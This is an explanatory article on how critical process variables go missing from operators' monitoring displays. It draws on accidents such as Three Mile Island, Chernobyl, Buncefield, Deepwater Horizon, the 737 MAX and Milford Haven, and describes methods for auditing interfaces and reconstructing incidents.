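# Critical variables missing from monitoring displays, and how to audit interfaces for them

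## Where a variable can go missing between the process and the screen

People who run refineries, power stations and aircraft, and lately people who look after deployed AI models, usually monitor the system through an interface, meaning everything they use to learn its state and act on it, including screens, panels, alarms and controls. A refinery operator may sit several hundred feet from the vessels, and couldn't see the liquid through the steel even when standing next to them. Whatever the operator knows about that liquid has come through a sensor, a cable, a computer and a screen. A quantity can be lost anywhere along that route, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

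Accident investigators keep finding these gaps, and engineers have several methods for finding them before an accident. The cases and the methods share a few terms, and the example of a single tank can introduce most of them.

### From the tank to the operator

Suppose an operator is filling a tank ten metres tall with oil and wants to stop before it overflows. The operator needs to know the liquid level, which exists whether or not anybody measures it. Even "level" is a simplification, though, because a boiling liquid froths and has no clean surface.

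A variable can also go missing at the sensor. A common type of level transmitter measures the difference in pressure, Δp, between a tapping near the bottom of the tank and another higher up. It converts this into a height by h = Δp / (ρg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ρ is the density that a technician assumed during calibration. If the upper tapping is three metres above the lower one, the transmitter covers only those three metres, so it reads 100 percent whether the liquid is at the upper tapping or near the top of the tank. If the transmitter was calibrated for oil at 800 kilograms per cubic metre and the oil's density falls to 700 as it warms, the reading is an eighth too low.

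The transmitter then sends its reading down a cable, traditionally as an electric current that ranges from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the span to 20 at the top. Because the scale starts at 4 rather than zero, the receiving equipment can distinguish an empty tank from a cut wire. However, a plain current signal carries only one number, so it can't also indicate how reliable the reading is.

The cable ends at a distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that collects the plant's measurements, runs the automatic controls (opening an outlet valve a little when the level rises, for example) and draws the operator's screens. It is called "distributed" because many small controllers, often near the equipment, share the work. A large refinery can have several thousand inputs and outputs, and for each one an engineer has to choose a range, a refresh rate, and whether it appears on a screen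 or enters a calculation. So the system may receive the level even though no screen shows it. It may also keep displaying the last value it received after the connection has failed, if nobody set it up to mark old data.

The next place a variable can go missing is the screen page. Each page covers one portion of the plant, and the operator may not have the tank's page open.

The last place a variable can go missing is the operator's attention, which alarms are meant to draw. IChemE (2021), the chemical engineers' institution, gives the usual industry definition, taken from the guide EEMUA 191. An alarm is an audible or visible signal of an equipment malfunction, a process malfunction or an abnormal condition. By this definition, a signal that a pump has stopped when it should is not an alarm. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE),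 adds that every alarm should have a defined response and a threshold that leaves the operator enough time to carry out that response.

An alarm can make up for a display page that nobody has open, but not for a missing sensor, because it works by comparing a measurement with a threshold. A high-level alarm set at 72 percent of the transmitter's span also doesn't show how far above 72 percent the liquid has risen. When the alarm is silent, operators can't tell from the silence alone whether the level is fine or the alarm is broken.

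### What makes a variable critical

A critical variable is a quantity the operator must know, or be able to infer in time, to keep the system within safe limits. An omission is a critical variable that the operator cannot get from the interface in the form and time the task requires. For example, if a tank will overflow in one minute and its level is on a page that takes two minutes to find, the level is an omission even if the reading is accurate.

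These definitions make "critical" relative to a task. While an automatic controller holds the level steady and an independent device stands ready to shut the inlet valve, the operator can ignore the number for hours. If the operator switches the controller to manual for a startup, the level becomes the thing to watch. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980) has the same idea built into its categories. The guide sorts the variables that a reactor crew needs in an accident into five types. For four of them, which cover such matters as whether the safety functions are working and whether the barriers to radioactivity are holding, it provides minimum lists. For Type A, the information operators need for manual actions that no automatic control performs, it provides none, because the contents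 depend on which actions the plant's designer has left to people. Two otherwise similar reactors can therefore have different critical variables. (The Commission has revised the guide since. The fifth revision, *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), endorses an engineering society's standard, with exceptions.)

Whether a variable is critical also depends on the hazard. Running dry may wreck a pump that draws from the tank, so to protect the pump the operator needs to know the level in the bottom metre. To prevent overflow, the operator needs to know the level in the top metre. An instrument that covers only the lowest three metres covers all of the range needed to protect the pump but none of the range needed to prevent overflow.

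Nobody can spot a missing variable by looking at the screen alone. An auditor has to compare the screen with a list of tasks and hazards, and if the list leaves out a hazard, the screen will look complete. After an accident, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and treat every quantity the operator didn't see as critical. The best protection against both mistakes is to state the task, the hazard and the deadline before calling a variable missing.

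### Five kinds of omission

The tank's level, or any other critical variable, can be absent in five ways.

- The plant never measures it. A barbecue gas bottle has no gauge, so the cook finds out it is empty when the flame dies.
- The plant measures it but the interface doesn't show it. Many cars measure coolant temperature continuously and give the driver only a red lamp.
- The interface shows the parts on separate pages, and neither the computer nor the operator combines them. A banking app has income on one tab and spending on another, and the customer does the subtraction after the card fails.
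- A stand-in reading takes its place, meaning an indication of something other than the variable of interest. A lift button lights up because somebody pressed it, whether or not the lift is moving.
- The interface shows it off scale or out of date. A bathroom scale that stops at 130 kilograms gives the same figure for everyone heavier.

Whether a missing variable is unmeasured or just not displayed matters partly because the repairs differ so much in cost. Adding a sensor may mean cutting into a vessel during a shutdown, while putting an existing measurement on a page is mostly configuration work.

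The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that designers had sometimes chosen an instrument's range from the setpoint of an alarm or automatic protection. Such an instrument covers normal operation plus a margin, and goes off scale in the accident for which the operator would most want it. For a few important variables, the commission's guide recommends ranges far beyond what the design calculations predict. Its example is a pressure gauge for the containment, the building around the reactor, that reads up to the pressure at which the building would burst. A wider range can reduce accuracy in ordinary use, so the guide also allows several instruments with overlapping ranges.

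### The material balance

The omission that comes from separate pages is the hardest to see, because every number involved is there. What the operator lacks is a relation between them, and for a tank the relation is the material balance: what flows in minus what flows out equals what accumulates. In symbols,

dV/dt = q_in − q_out

where V is the volume of liquid in the tank, q_in and q_out are the volumes flowing in and out per hour, and dV/dt is the rate at which V changes.

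Suppose the ten-metre tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, an inflow of 60 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 20. The volume grows by 40 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises two metres an hour. Starting from three metres above the floor, the tank overflows in three and a half hours. If three metres is also the top of the transmitter's span, the level reading stays at 100 percent throughout. Neither flow looks odd by itself, so the only warning is the difference between them, which somebody has to calculate.

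Operators do this calculation in practice. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, describes it in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) as a method for times when flows may be out of balance or the level is uncertain, such as during startup.

The volume balance assumes constant density, so where temperatures change a lot, the balance has to use mass instead. It also has to include every stream. Because it gives only the change in volume, the operator needs a reliable starting value, and flowmeter errors add up from there. If both meters in the example are wrong by 2 percent in the worst combination, the estimated level drifts by about 8 centimetres an hour. That is too inaccurate for billing a customer but accurate enough to show that a tank is about to overflow.

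### From wall panels to screens

Two numbers on separate pages are arguably not missing, since the operator could have opened both. That argument assumes operators will look up information that is a few keystrokes away, and the history of control rooms provides some evidence on whether they do.

In older control rooms, operators walked along panels where every gauge and switch had a fixed place, and they could take in a whole section at a glance. Plant owners later moved to computer screens. According to EPRI (2009), the electric power industry's research institute, most power-plant operator screens date from the 1980s and 1990s, when no guidelines for designing them existed. In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the result a "keyhole effect". The computer offers much more data than the panels did,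 sometimes in thousands of display pages, but the operator sees only a few at a time. The commission's second volume on the subject includes a display system with over 1,100 pages. A modern console may have six to eight screens per operator, but the ISA, the automation engineers' society, warns that someone absorbed in one unit can still miss the early signs of trouble in another.

The 2002 study drew on interviews with specialists from many industries, scenario walkthroughs at seven process-control facilities and two simulator studies. Operators often made do with the pages already in front of them instead of looking for better ones. This made sense under pressure, because searching took attention away from the disturbance, but operators showed the same reluctance when the workload was light. Sometimes they didn't know that the information existed. In control rooms with both panels and screens,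 operators in difficulty often went to the panels.

The researchers admitted that very few studies had addressed the question directly. Their conclusion that these habits could endanger a plant rests on a group of experts judging a hypothetical refit, not on accident records. But several kinds of evidence showed the behaviour itself, which is reason enough to count a pair of readings that is never combined as an omission when the task leaves little time for searching.

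A large overview display on the control-room wall is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) reports two simulator studies in which 25 licensed operators answered timed questions about plant conditions. The operators used the overview alone, their workstation screens alone, or both, and their accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between these conditions in either study. But the experimenters had opened the necessary pages in advance and told the operators not to touch the interface, so the studies left out the searching that an overview is supposed to reduce.

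The old panels had gaps too, such as the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island in 1979. And unlike a row of gauges, a computer can subtract one flow from another and plot the difference, if somebody sets it up.

### False readings and buried ones

An omission would remain even if every instrument worked perfectly, which distinguishes it from a false reading, where the interface shows the right quantity with the wrong value. For example, a perfect transmitter with a three-metre range cannot measure the top of a ten-metre tank, and a perfect lamp wired to a valve's command shows only the command, not the valve's position.

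A missing variable is a different problem from an accurate reading lost among others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly twelve hours before a 2022 fire that killed two employees at an Ohio refinery, an average of more than fifty every ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an EEMUA 191 benchmark of fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Board's full report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), lists this "alarm flood" as a separate safety issue. Adding another indication to an interface in that condition could make the flood worse, which is a good reason to diagnose the two problems separately.

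Accidents usually combine several of these failures. Suppose the oil in the tank rises to six metres, well above both of the transmitter's tappings, and is then heated. The pressure difference between the tappings now depends only on the oil's density, so as the oil warms and its density drops from 800 to 700 kilograms per cubic metre, the reading falls from 100 percent to 87.5 while the real level keeps rising. The off-scale reading has become a false one, which is believable if the operator expected the level to fall. The material balance would contradict it, but the inflow and outflow are displayed on different pages. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a combination much like this behind the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 people after operators overfilled a tall tower during a startup.

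## How critical variables drop out of displays

Investigators have also found critical variables missing from the displays of two nuclear power stations, a fuel depot, an oil rig and an airliner, for a different reason each time.

### A lamp for the command, no gauge for the water

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a circuit of high-pressure water carries heat away from the core. A connected tank, called the pressurizer, controls the pressure. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and the pressure in the circuit rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have, but then failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

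The operators at Three Mile Island had a lamp for the relief valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that they relied on the lamp and didn't heed other indications. The control room had gained the lamp only a year earlier, after the valve had stuck open once before, so someone had noticed that the valve's position was missing but had displayed the signal instead. The signal is easier to display because it already passes through the control cabinets, whereas showing the valve's position takes a sensor on the valve and a separate cable.

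High temperature in the pipe behind the relief valve was another clue, but it had lost its value because operators were used to it. Steam that passes the relief valve heats this pipe, and the plant's procedures called for closing a backup valve whenever the pipe exceeded 130°F. According to the President's Commission, the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks before the accident, and the backup valve was still open. No one had given the operators adequate information about the temperatures to expect after the relief valve had opened.

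The more serious gap was the water level in the reactor vessel, which holds the core. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so there seemed to be no need for a level instrument. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, which works as long as the rest of the circuit is full of liquid. If there is a hole at the top of the pressurizer, however, the pressure drops, water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The level there can then rise while the core is losing water.

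That reading led the operators to cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, and its level was climbing. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators could arguably have inferred the loss of water. A rising pressurizer level with falling pressure fits a leak at the top of the pressurizer, and the two had appeared together in 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox and at another utility had analysed the problem more than a year before the accident, but nobody passed their analysis on to the operators. A better-trained crew might have managed with the same panel, but for the crew on shift, who had to infer the water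 level in time, its absence from the display was an omission.

### A number computed fifty metres away

At Chernobyl the critical quantity, the *operating reactivity margin*, did exist as a number. Operators control a reactor by moving neutron-absorbing rods into and out of the core. Withdrawing a rod adds *reactivity*, a measure of how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. The operating reactivity margin is the extra reactivity the core would gain if the operator withdrew every rod still in it, expressed as a number of standard rods. The operating procedures set a minimum of 15.

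A low margin was dangerous for two reasons specific to this type of reactor, the RBMK. Steam bubbles in the cooling water could increase the reactivity, and this effect grew as the margin shrank. The rods also had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod started down, its graphite replaced water in the lower part of the core. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, an emergency shutdown could initially speed up the reaction.

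A Soviet state commission used research done after the accident to quantify how the margin affected an emergency shutdown. With a margin of about 30 rods, the shutdown quickly and strongly reduced reactivity. With about 15, it reduced reactivity only slightly over the first six seconds. With seven, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds. An operator who didn't know the margin therefore couldn't know whether the emergency button would stop the reactor.

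INSAG-7, the revised account of the Chernobyl accident published in 1992 by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprinted the Soviet findings. The computer that calculated the reactivity margin was about 50 metres from the control console. It took in about 4,000 measurements and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each cycle, because its designers had intended it as a guide to steady operation. It also became unreliable during the test that ended in the accident, and the advisory group thought the operator probably did not know the margin.

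Even a working computer would have been too slow to help the operator. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives a margin of eight rods at 01:22:30 on 26 April 1986, calculated afterwards from the plant's records. The operator pressed the emergency button 70 seconds later, but one cycle of the computer took roughly ten times that long.

The designers had provided no alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin. Yet in 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that running the reactor below the minimum margin was the staff's main error. They announced two devices only after the accident: a recorder with a display on the control board, and an instrument that would shut the reactor down when the margin fell too far.

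A display alone might not have saved the reactor. The operators believed the minimum margin was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that a low margin strengthened the effect of the steam. They had already run below the minimum for several hours the previous day. The margin is also an imperfect measure because it gives little information about where the rods are, and a rod helps in an emergency only if it starts where a small movement absorbs many neutrons. The IAEA group came to question the concept for this reason. Another dial would have shown the crew which rule they were breaking, but the evidence more strongly supports an automatic shutdown.

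### Petrol arriving at somebody else's rate

Several companies shared the Buncefield oil depot north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 on one company's site was filling with petrol from a pipeline that ended on a neighbouring company's site. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board (2006) reconstructed the night's events in its initial report.

Filling began around 19:00 at about 550 cubic metres an hour. The depot closed to road tankers at about midnight, and a stock check that finished around 01:30 found nothing abnormal. From about 03:00 the tank's level gauge stopped changing, although petrol kept arriving at the same rate. Based on calculations, the tank was full at about 05:20. A separate switch, which should have cut off the supply when the level got very high, apparently failed. Petrol ran down the outside of the tank and formed a cloud of vapour, which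 exploded at 06:01.

Petrol left the depot by road tanker, and the tankers had stopped, so practically everything that came in had to stay in the tank. Between 03:00 and 05:20 nearly 1,300 cubic metres arrived, but the gauge showed no change. Anyone who could see the inflow and the level side by side could have found the gauge fault within minutes.

But someone else controlled the inflow. Britain's regulators found in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) that supervisors at the receiving site had little control over the flow in this pipeline and too little information about it. They relied on the gauge and its alarms to know when to act, but a gauge stuck below its alarm threshold never triggers the alarm.

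The pipeline rate rose to around 890 cubic metres an hour between 05:50 and 06:00 that night, when the tank had already been overflowing for half an hour, so the change added to the cloud but didn't cause the overflow. The supervisors were still vulnerable to such a change. If the rate had gone up at 03:00, the tank would have been full in under an hour and a half, and a supervisor who had calculated the finishing time from the old rate would have been almost an hour late. When one company sends and another receives, the receiver's screen has to show the flow and any change to it, even if the sender owns the meter.

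### Two flows that the work made impossible to compare

Drillers keep oil and gas out of an unfinished well with the weight of a heavy fluid, called mud, inside it. If more fluid comes out of the well than the pumps send down, oil or gas is probably entering at the bottom, and the crew has to close the well quickly. This is the same material balance as before, with a well in place of the tank. It is easy to check in routine drilling because the pumps draw mud from tanks known as pits, and the mud returns to the same pits. The total volume in the pits should hardly change, so a gain suggests that oil or gas is entering the well.

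On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and replacing mud in it with seawater. *Macondo* (2011), the chief counsel's report for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the details. The pumps were taking water from the sea, so the returning mud raised the level in the pits even if nothing was wrong. The crew was also moving mud between pits, and earlier in the day had been sending mud to a supply ship. Shortly after nine, they began discharging the returning fluid overboard through a route that bypassed the flow meter used by the mud logger, a contractor whose job included watching for such gains. The well blew out later that evening and eleven men died.

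The rig had the sensors needed for the comparison, and the comparison worked on most days. The crew disabled it through the order in which they did their tasks, so an audit of the equipment alone would have found nothing missing.

One good clue remained on the driller's screens. The pumps were off for a few minutes just after nine, so the pressure in the drill pipe should have held steady, but it rose by about 250 pounds per square inch. But the crew had stopped the pumps to run a different test, and the increase is much easier to see on a chart after the accident, when the reader knows where to look. The Commission pointed out that the system depended on the right person looking at the right data at the right moment, and saw no reason why a computer couldn't detect such anomalies and raise an alarm.

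### An alert that came with an optional gauge

An airliner's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. The Boeing 737 MAX measures it with two vanes, one on each side of the nose. If their readings differed by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds, an "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays. Boeing intended this message to be standard on every 737 MAX.

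Airlines could also buy a gauge that showed the angle itself, but most didn't. The display software tied the message to the gauge, so the message could never appear on an aircraft without one. Boeing discovered this in 2017, soon after the first deliveries, according to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). It postponed the fix to a software update planned for 2020 and did not tell the airlines.

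On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The plane had two angle-of-attack vanes, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and one was reading about 21 degrees higher than the other. A flight-control program called MCAS, which relied on a single vane, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

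Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on the accident, listed the missing message among the contributing factors. Maintenance engineers use alerts too. The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, but because the message didn't appear, that crew couldn't report it, and the engineers who serviced the aircraft overnight had nothing to point them to the vane. Boeing maintained that neither the gauge nor the message was necessary for safe flight, and the message would not have mentioned MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of.

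This case may be the most uncomfortable of the five for an auditor, because the alert was in the specification and a paper check of requirements against features would have passed it. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to feed two different angles into an aircraft or simulator with the customer's options and look at the display.

### Design habits behind the gaps

Boeing's alert was missing because of an error, but most gaps of this kind result from ordinary design practice. Engineers usually start designing a display from the list of instruments. Each instrument has a tag number, and each tag gets a box on a page. The difference between two flows has no tag because no instrument measures it, so it gets no box unless somebody asks for one.

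Giving each sensor its own gauge has a real merit, because the other readings stay usable when one sensor fails. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010), a review for the NRC, describes what happened when one team combined the readings instead. The team drew 35 sensor readings as a single shape based on the steam cycle of a nuclear power plant. Novices, graduate students and professional operators detected and diagnosed faults better with the shape than with conventional gauges. But when a single sensor failed, the whole shape was distorted and became extremely hard to interpret, whereas separate gauges would still have given the operator 34 good readings.

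A combined display is also only as good as the sensors behind it. Suppose that a tank has no inflow meter and the computer calculates the inflow by rearranging the material balance:

q_in = dV/dt + q_out

where dV/dt comes from the level transmitter. If the transmitter drifts upwards, the calculated inflow goes up as well, and the screen shows a perfectly consistent picture of a tank that is filling. If the transmitter sticks, dV/dt is zero and the calculated inflow equals the outflow. At Buncefield, where practically nothing was leaving the tank, an inflow calculated in this way would have read zero while petrol poured in. Only a separate flow meter can contradict the level gauge.

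Reising and Sanderson tested this with students who ran a simulated pasteurizer, as O'Hara and colleagues describe. Four groups of eleven used either a piping-style screen or one built by ecological interface design, which shows the relations between readings as well as the readings. Each type of screen had either a full set of sensors or a minimal set, with the remaining values calculated. The students had to diagnose whether the process or a sensor had failed. The ecological screen gave the best results with the full set of sensors and the worst with the minimal set. In every group but the best one, fewer than half the diagnoses were correct. Students running a simplified process are weak evidence about professional crews, though the algebra used to calculate the missing values would be the same in a refinery.

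The piping-style screen in that experiment is the usual one in industry. Designers copy it from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which already exists and which everyone on site can read. The diagram shows which pipe connects to which vessel and places each number where its instrument sits. This puts the two numbers an operator should subtract, a unit's feed and its product, at opposite edges or on separate sheets. The layout helps operators find a valve, but it doesn't help them notice that more is going in than coming out.

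Designers also tend to choose instruments and lay out screens for the plant's usual operating condition. Chernobyl's detectors are an extreme case. Those inside the core supported automatic control above 10 percent of full power. At low power, those control systems were switched off and the operator depended mainly on detectors outside the core. These were all mounted at the middle of the core's height, so they couldn't distinguish power at the top from power at the bottom. The IAEA group wrote that an operator in these conditions had to rely on experience and intuition, and might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The crew began the test at 200 megawatts of heat, about 6 percent of full power. Just before the accident, the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were running almost independently.

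A milder problem than a missing detector is a panel that shows a reading but not what it should be in the plant's current state. At Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, one set of level instruments was most accurate at the reactor's normal operating pressure. During an event at low pressure, the instruments read 40 inches, which was abnormally low for that pressure. The operators had no indication of the expected reading, and the NRC noted that they might have caught the falling water level earlier had they realised the reading was abnormal. A startup screen could show the expected value next to the actual one.

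The keyhole effect of computer screens makes all of this worse. The image comes from David Woods, an American researcher who studies how people work with complex machines. In *How Not to Have to Navigate Through Too Many Displays* (1997), he and Jennifer Watts argued that a large set of pages behind a small window gives the user the extra job of deciding where to look next. The user decides from what is already on the screen, so if that page looks normal, the user has no prompt to open the page that doesn't. The habit of giving each sensor its own indicator did less harm on the old panels, where two separate readings were at least both in view. British regulators found that the readings for many tanks at Buncefield shared a single screen, on which supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time.

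The last habit is leaving out an automatic system's *mode*, the rule it is following at a given moment, such as "hold this level" or "push the nose down until the angle is safe". Displays usually show the quantity under control and often the target, but not always the rule. The 737 MAX had no light or message for MCAS. When MCAS acted, the trim wheels beside the pilots turned, but they also turn during ordinary automatic trimming, so the pilots could not easily tell which program was moving them.

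In their review, O'Hara and colleagues found that people have great difficulty noticing when automation is degrading. They trust it because it usually works, they have other tasks, and it requires no action from them while it runs. When it fails outright, they have to work out the state of the plant and take over the controls at the same time. The reviewers acknowledge that much of this research comes from fields other than plant control rooms, but their advice is fairly easy to follow. They recommend displaying the automatic system's current and normal performance, so that an operator can see the difference before the system fails.

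### What another indicator costs

The NRC's experience after Three Mile Island suggests that designers resist measuring and displaying everything because of the cost. The regulator asked for instruments that would give an "unambiguous indication" that the core was losing its cooling, according to *Post-implementation review of inadequate core cooling instrumentation*, and wanted plants to consider measuring the water level in the vessel. Plants had to pay for more than basic sensors, because instruments that operators depend on in an accident have to survive it, and some of the new ones also had to withstand earthquakes. In a letter to the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, the NRC conceded that parts of its requirements, such as the earthquake standard for the thermometers at the top of the core, might cost some plants more than the benefit justified, and asked for figures.

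The regulator's safety advisers strongly supported measuring the level in the vessel. But from mid-1981, according to the NRC staff, they worried that nobody had clearly defined how operators should use the information. A new level gauge is of limited use to operators who don't know what action to take at each reading, and its readings may need interpreting at low pressure, as at Browns Ferry.

Each addition also competes for attention with what is already there, and Three Mile Island is an example of clutter as well as omission. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Operators also testified that an out-of-service tag had covered an indicator light for one of the emergency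 feedwater valves. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved it. The alarm flood at the BP-Husky refinery in 2022 showed that the danger remained.

The two problems conflict, but less than it might seem, because several of the omissions could have been fixed without a new box on the screen. The lamp at Three Mile Island would have taken up the same space if it had shown the valve's position. At Buncefield, one alarm that sounded when petrol was arriving but the level wasn't rising would have stayed silent on every normal night. Replacing two flows with their difference can simplify a page, provided the operator can still call up the originals when a sensor fails. O'Hara and colleagues suggest marking which numbers on a screen are measured and which are calculated, though they knew of no experiment showing that this helps.

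Missing sensors are harder to deal with, because each one costs money and designers have to choose which to install. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the water level in the reactor vessel was an obvious candidate. To see the need beforehand, a designer would have had to imagine a leak small enough to go unnoticed but large enough to uncover the core, and then ask what the operators would need to see. The President's Commission found that Burns and Roe had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident of any kind.

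## Finding omissions by reconstructing an incident

Engineers have learned much of what they know about missing variables by working backwards from accidents. An investigator who knows how an accident ended can calculate the conditions inside the plant and compare them with what the screens showed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board did this for the tower that overfilled at Texas City, comparing the calculated level with the displayed one. An auditor can use the same method on smaller incidents, including ones in which nobody was hurt.

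### From scattered records to a list of gaps

There is no standard procedure. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, complained that investigators shared few methods and often had to rely on common sense and their knowledge of the industry. A specialist in human error, he proposed five steps for working out what people saw and thought at the time. An auditor looking for gaps in an interface needs more engineering than that, and can proceed as follows:

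1. Collect the plant's logs, alarm records and shift notes, interview the people on duty, and test the instruments before anyone adjusts them.
2. Put all the records on one clock.
3. Use physics to work out the true state of the process at each moment.
4. Beside the true state, write down what each screen showed and, if possible, which screens the operators had open.
5. For each decision the operators made, list the information they would have needed.
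6. For each item on that list, ask whether the interface could have supplied it in time.

Putting the records on one clock takes work because a plant's computers and recorders often have unsynchronized clocks. The investigator looks for events that several devices recorded, such as a power cut. Suppose a log records a power dip at 8:31 that happened at 8:29, and an explosion at 13:27 that happened at 13:23. The log's clock was two minutes fast at the first event and four minutes fast at the second, so an entry marked 11:00 belongs at about 10:57. One shared event is enough to correct a constant error, but detecting a clock that runs fast or slow requires two, preferably hours apart.

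The true state is usually a calculation as well. For a vessel of liquid, the investigator adds up the material balance over time:

V(t) = V(t₀) + ∫ (q_in − q_out) dt

where V(t₀) is the volume at some moment when the investigator is sure of it, and the integral is the net inflow since then. If nobody knows whether a valve was open, the investigator can do the calculation once with the valve open and once with it shut. The right version should fit evidence that doesn't depend on the valve's indicator, such as the time at which a relief valve lifted.

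A control system may log every alarm without logging which page the operator had open, so the investigator has to infer what people saw from what they did. Dekker suggests looking for moments when they seem to have changed their minds, because something they had just seen or heard may have prompted it. He also advises describing events in the operators' own terms. A second investigator can check "she opened the drain again at 10:40" against the log, but not "she lost situation awareness".

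Investigators may need to divide a long incident into episodes, and they have to decide where it begins. Every event has earlier causes, so the starting point is partly arbitrary. Dekker asks investigators to state it and explain their choice.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning in 1994, lightning from a thunderstorm started a fire in the crude distillation unit of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. That morning, the operators shut down most of the refinery but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the explosion that followed to combined failures in management, equipment and control systems. One was a valve stuck shut at the outlet of the debutaniser, a vessel that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquid. Pumps kept sending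 liquid in, and once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare where the refinery burned off waste gas.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives a timeline in its accident database. The cracker briefly lost its feed after 7:47 and had it back by 8:00. Later a compressor shut down, which sent a large load of gas to the flare system. The drum that separated liquid from this gas overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe not designed to carry it. The pipe broke at a bend and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, and the cloud exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six people had minor injuries. Few employees were on site because it was a Sunday, which helped to prevent a disaster.

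HSE's investigators had poor records. New entries had overwritten four of the 16 alarm journals, four clocks disagreed, and 24 of the 39 instrument loops they tested (each a sensor or valve with its wiring and controller) needed correction. According to the Joint Research Centre, the tests covered instruments whose incorrect behaviour had contributed to the accident, so 24 in 39 is not an estimate for the whole refinery. A loop can also need correction without having misled anybody. Even so, the investigators had to check every reading before relying on it.

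The main finding didn't depend on precise timing. The control system had signalled the debutaniser's outlet valve to open and showed it as open. Liquid passing through it should have reached the next vessel, but that vessel read empty for about four hours. With feed entering the debutaniser, the likely explanations were that the valve was shut or the level gauge was wrong, and either would have justified sending someone outside to look.

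The interface therefore showed a stand-in reading instead of the valve's true position, much as at Three Mile Island. It is more debatable whether the operators could have inferred the true position. They had two readings that contradicted each other, but no screen showed them together.

A balance for the whole unit would have taken more work by hand. The products left in five streams and no screen gave an overview, so an operator would have had to find six flows, add up five of them and subtract the total from the feed:

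dM/dt = m_in − (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅)

where M is the mass inside the unit and each m is a flow in tonnes per hour. To see how well this works with imperfect meters, suppose that a unit takes in 100 tonnes an hour and every meter may be 2 percent out. In the worst case the feed is wrong by 2 tonnes and the products together are wrong by another 2, so an imbalance of more than 4 tonnes an hour must be real. If a stream that normally carries 20 tonnes stops, the balance shows it clearly. If a stream of 3 tonnes stops, the operator might never notice. After a morning of power dips the flows would also have been swinging about, and the operator would have had to average them over several minutes.

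The control system raised 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. This alarm flood limited what the operators could work out themselves. They had time for a five-minute calculation at ten in the morning, but no longer did by a quarter past one.

HSE published its full report in 1997, eight years before the Texas City explosion. Recommendation 3 was that display systems should give an overview of the process, including summaries of the mass and volume balances where appropriate. Recommendation 4 was that operators should know how to do simple balance checks when they have trouble with a level or a flow. Both are useful, because a balance on the screen can alert an operator who suspects nothing, and an operator who can calculate one by hand still has a check when the displayed balance omits a stream or uses a faulty meter. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet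 Line Rupture*, a one-page summary in an IChemE database, restates the lesson as an overview with mass and heat balances, which would add temperature readings as a further check.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

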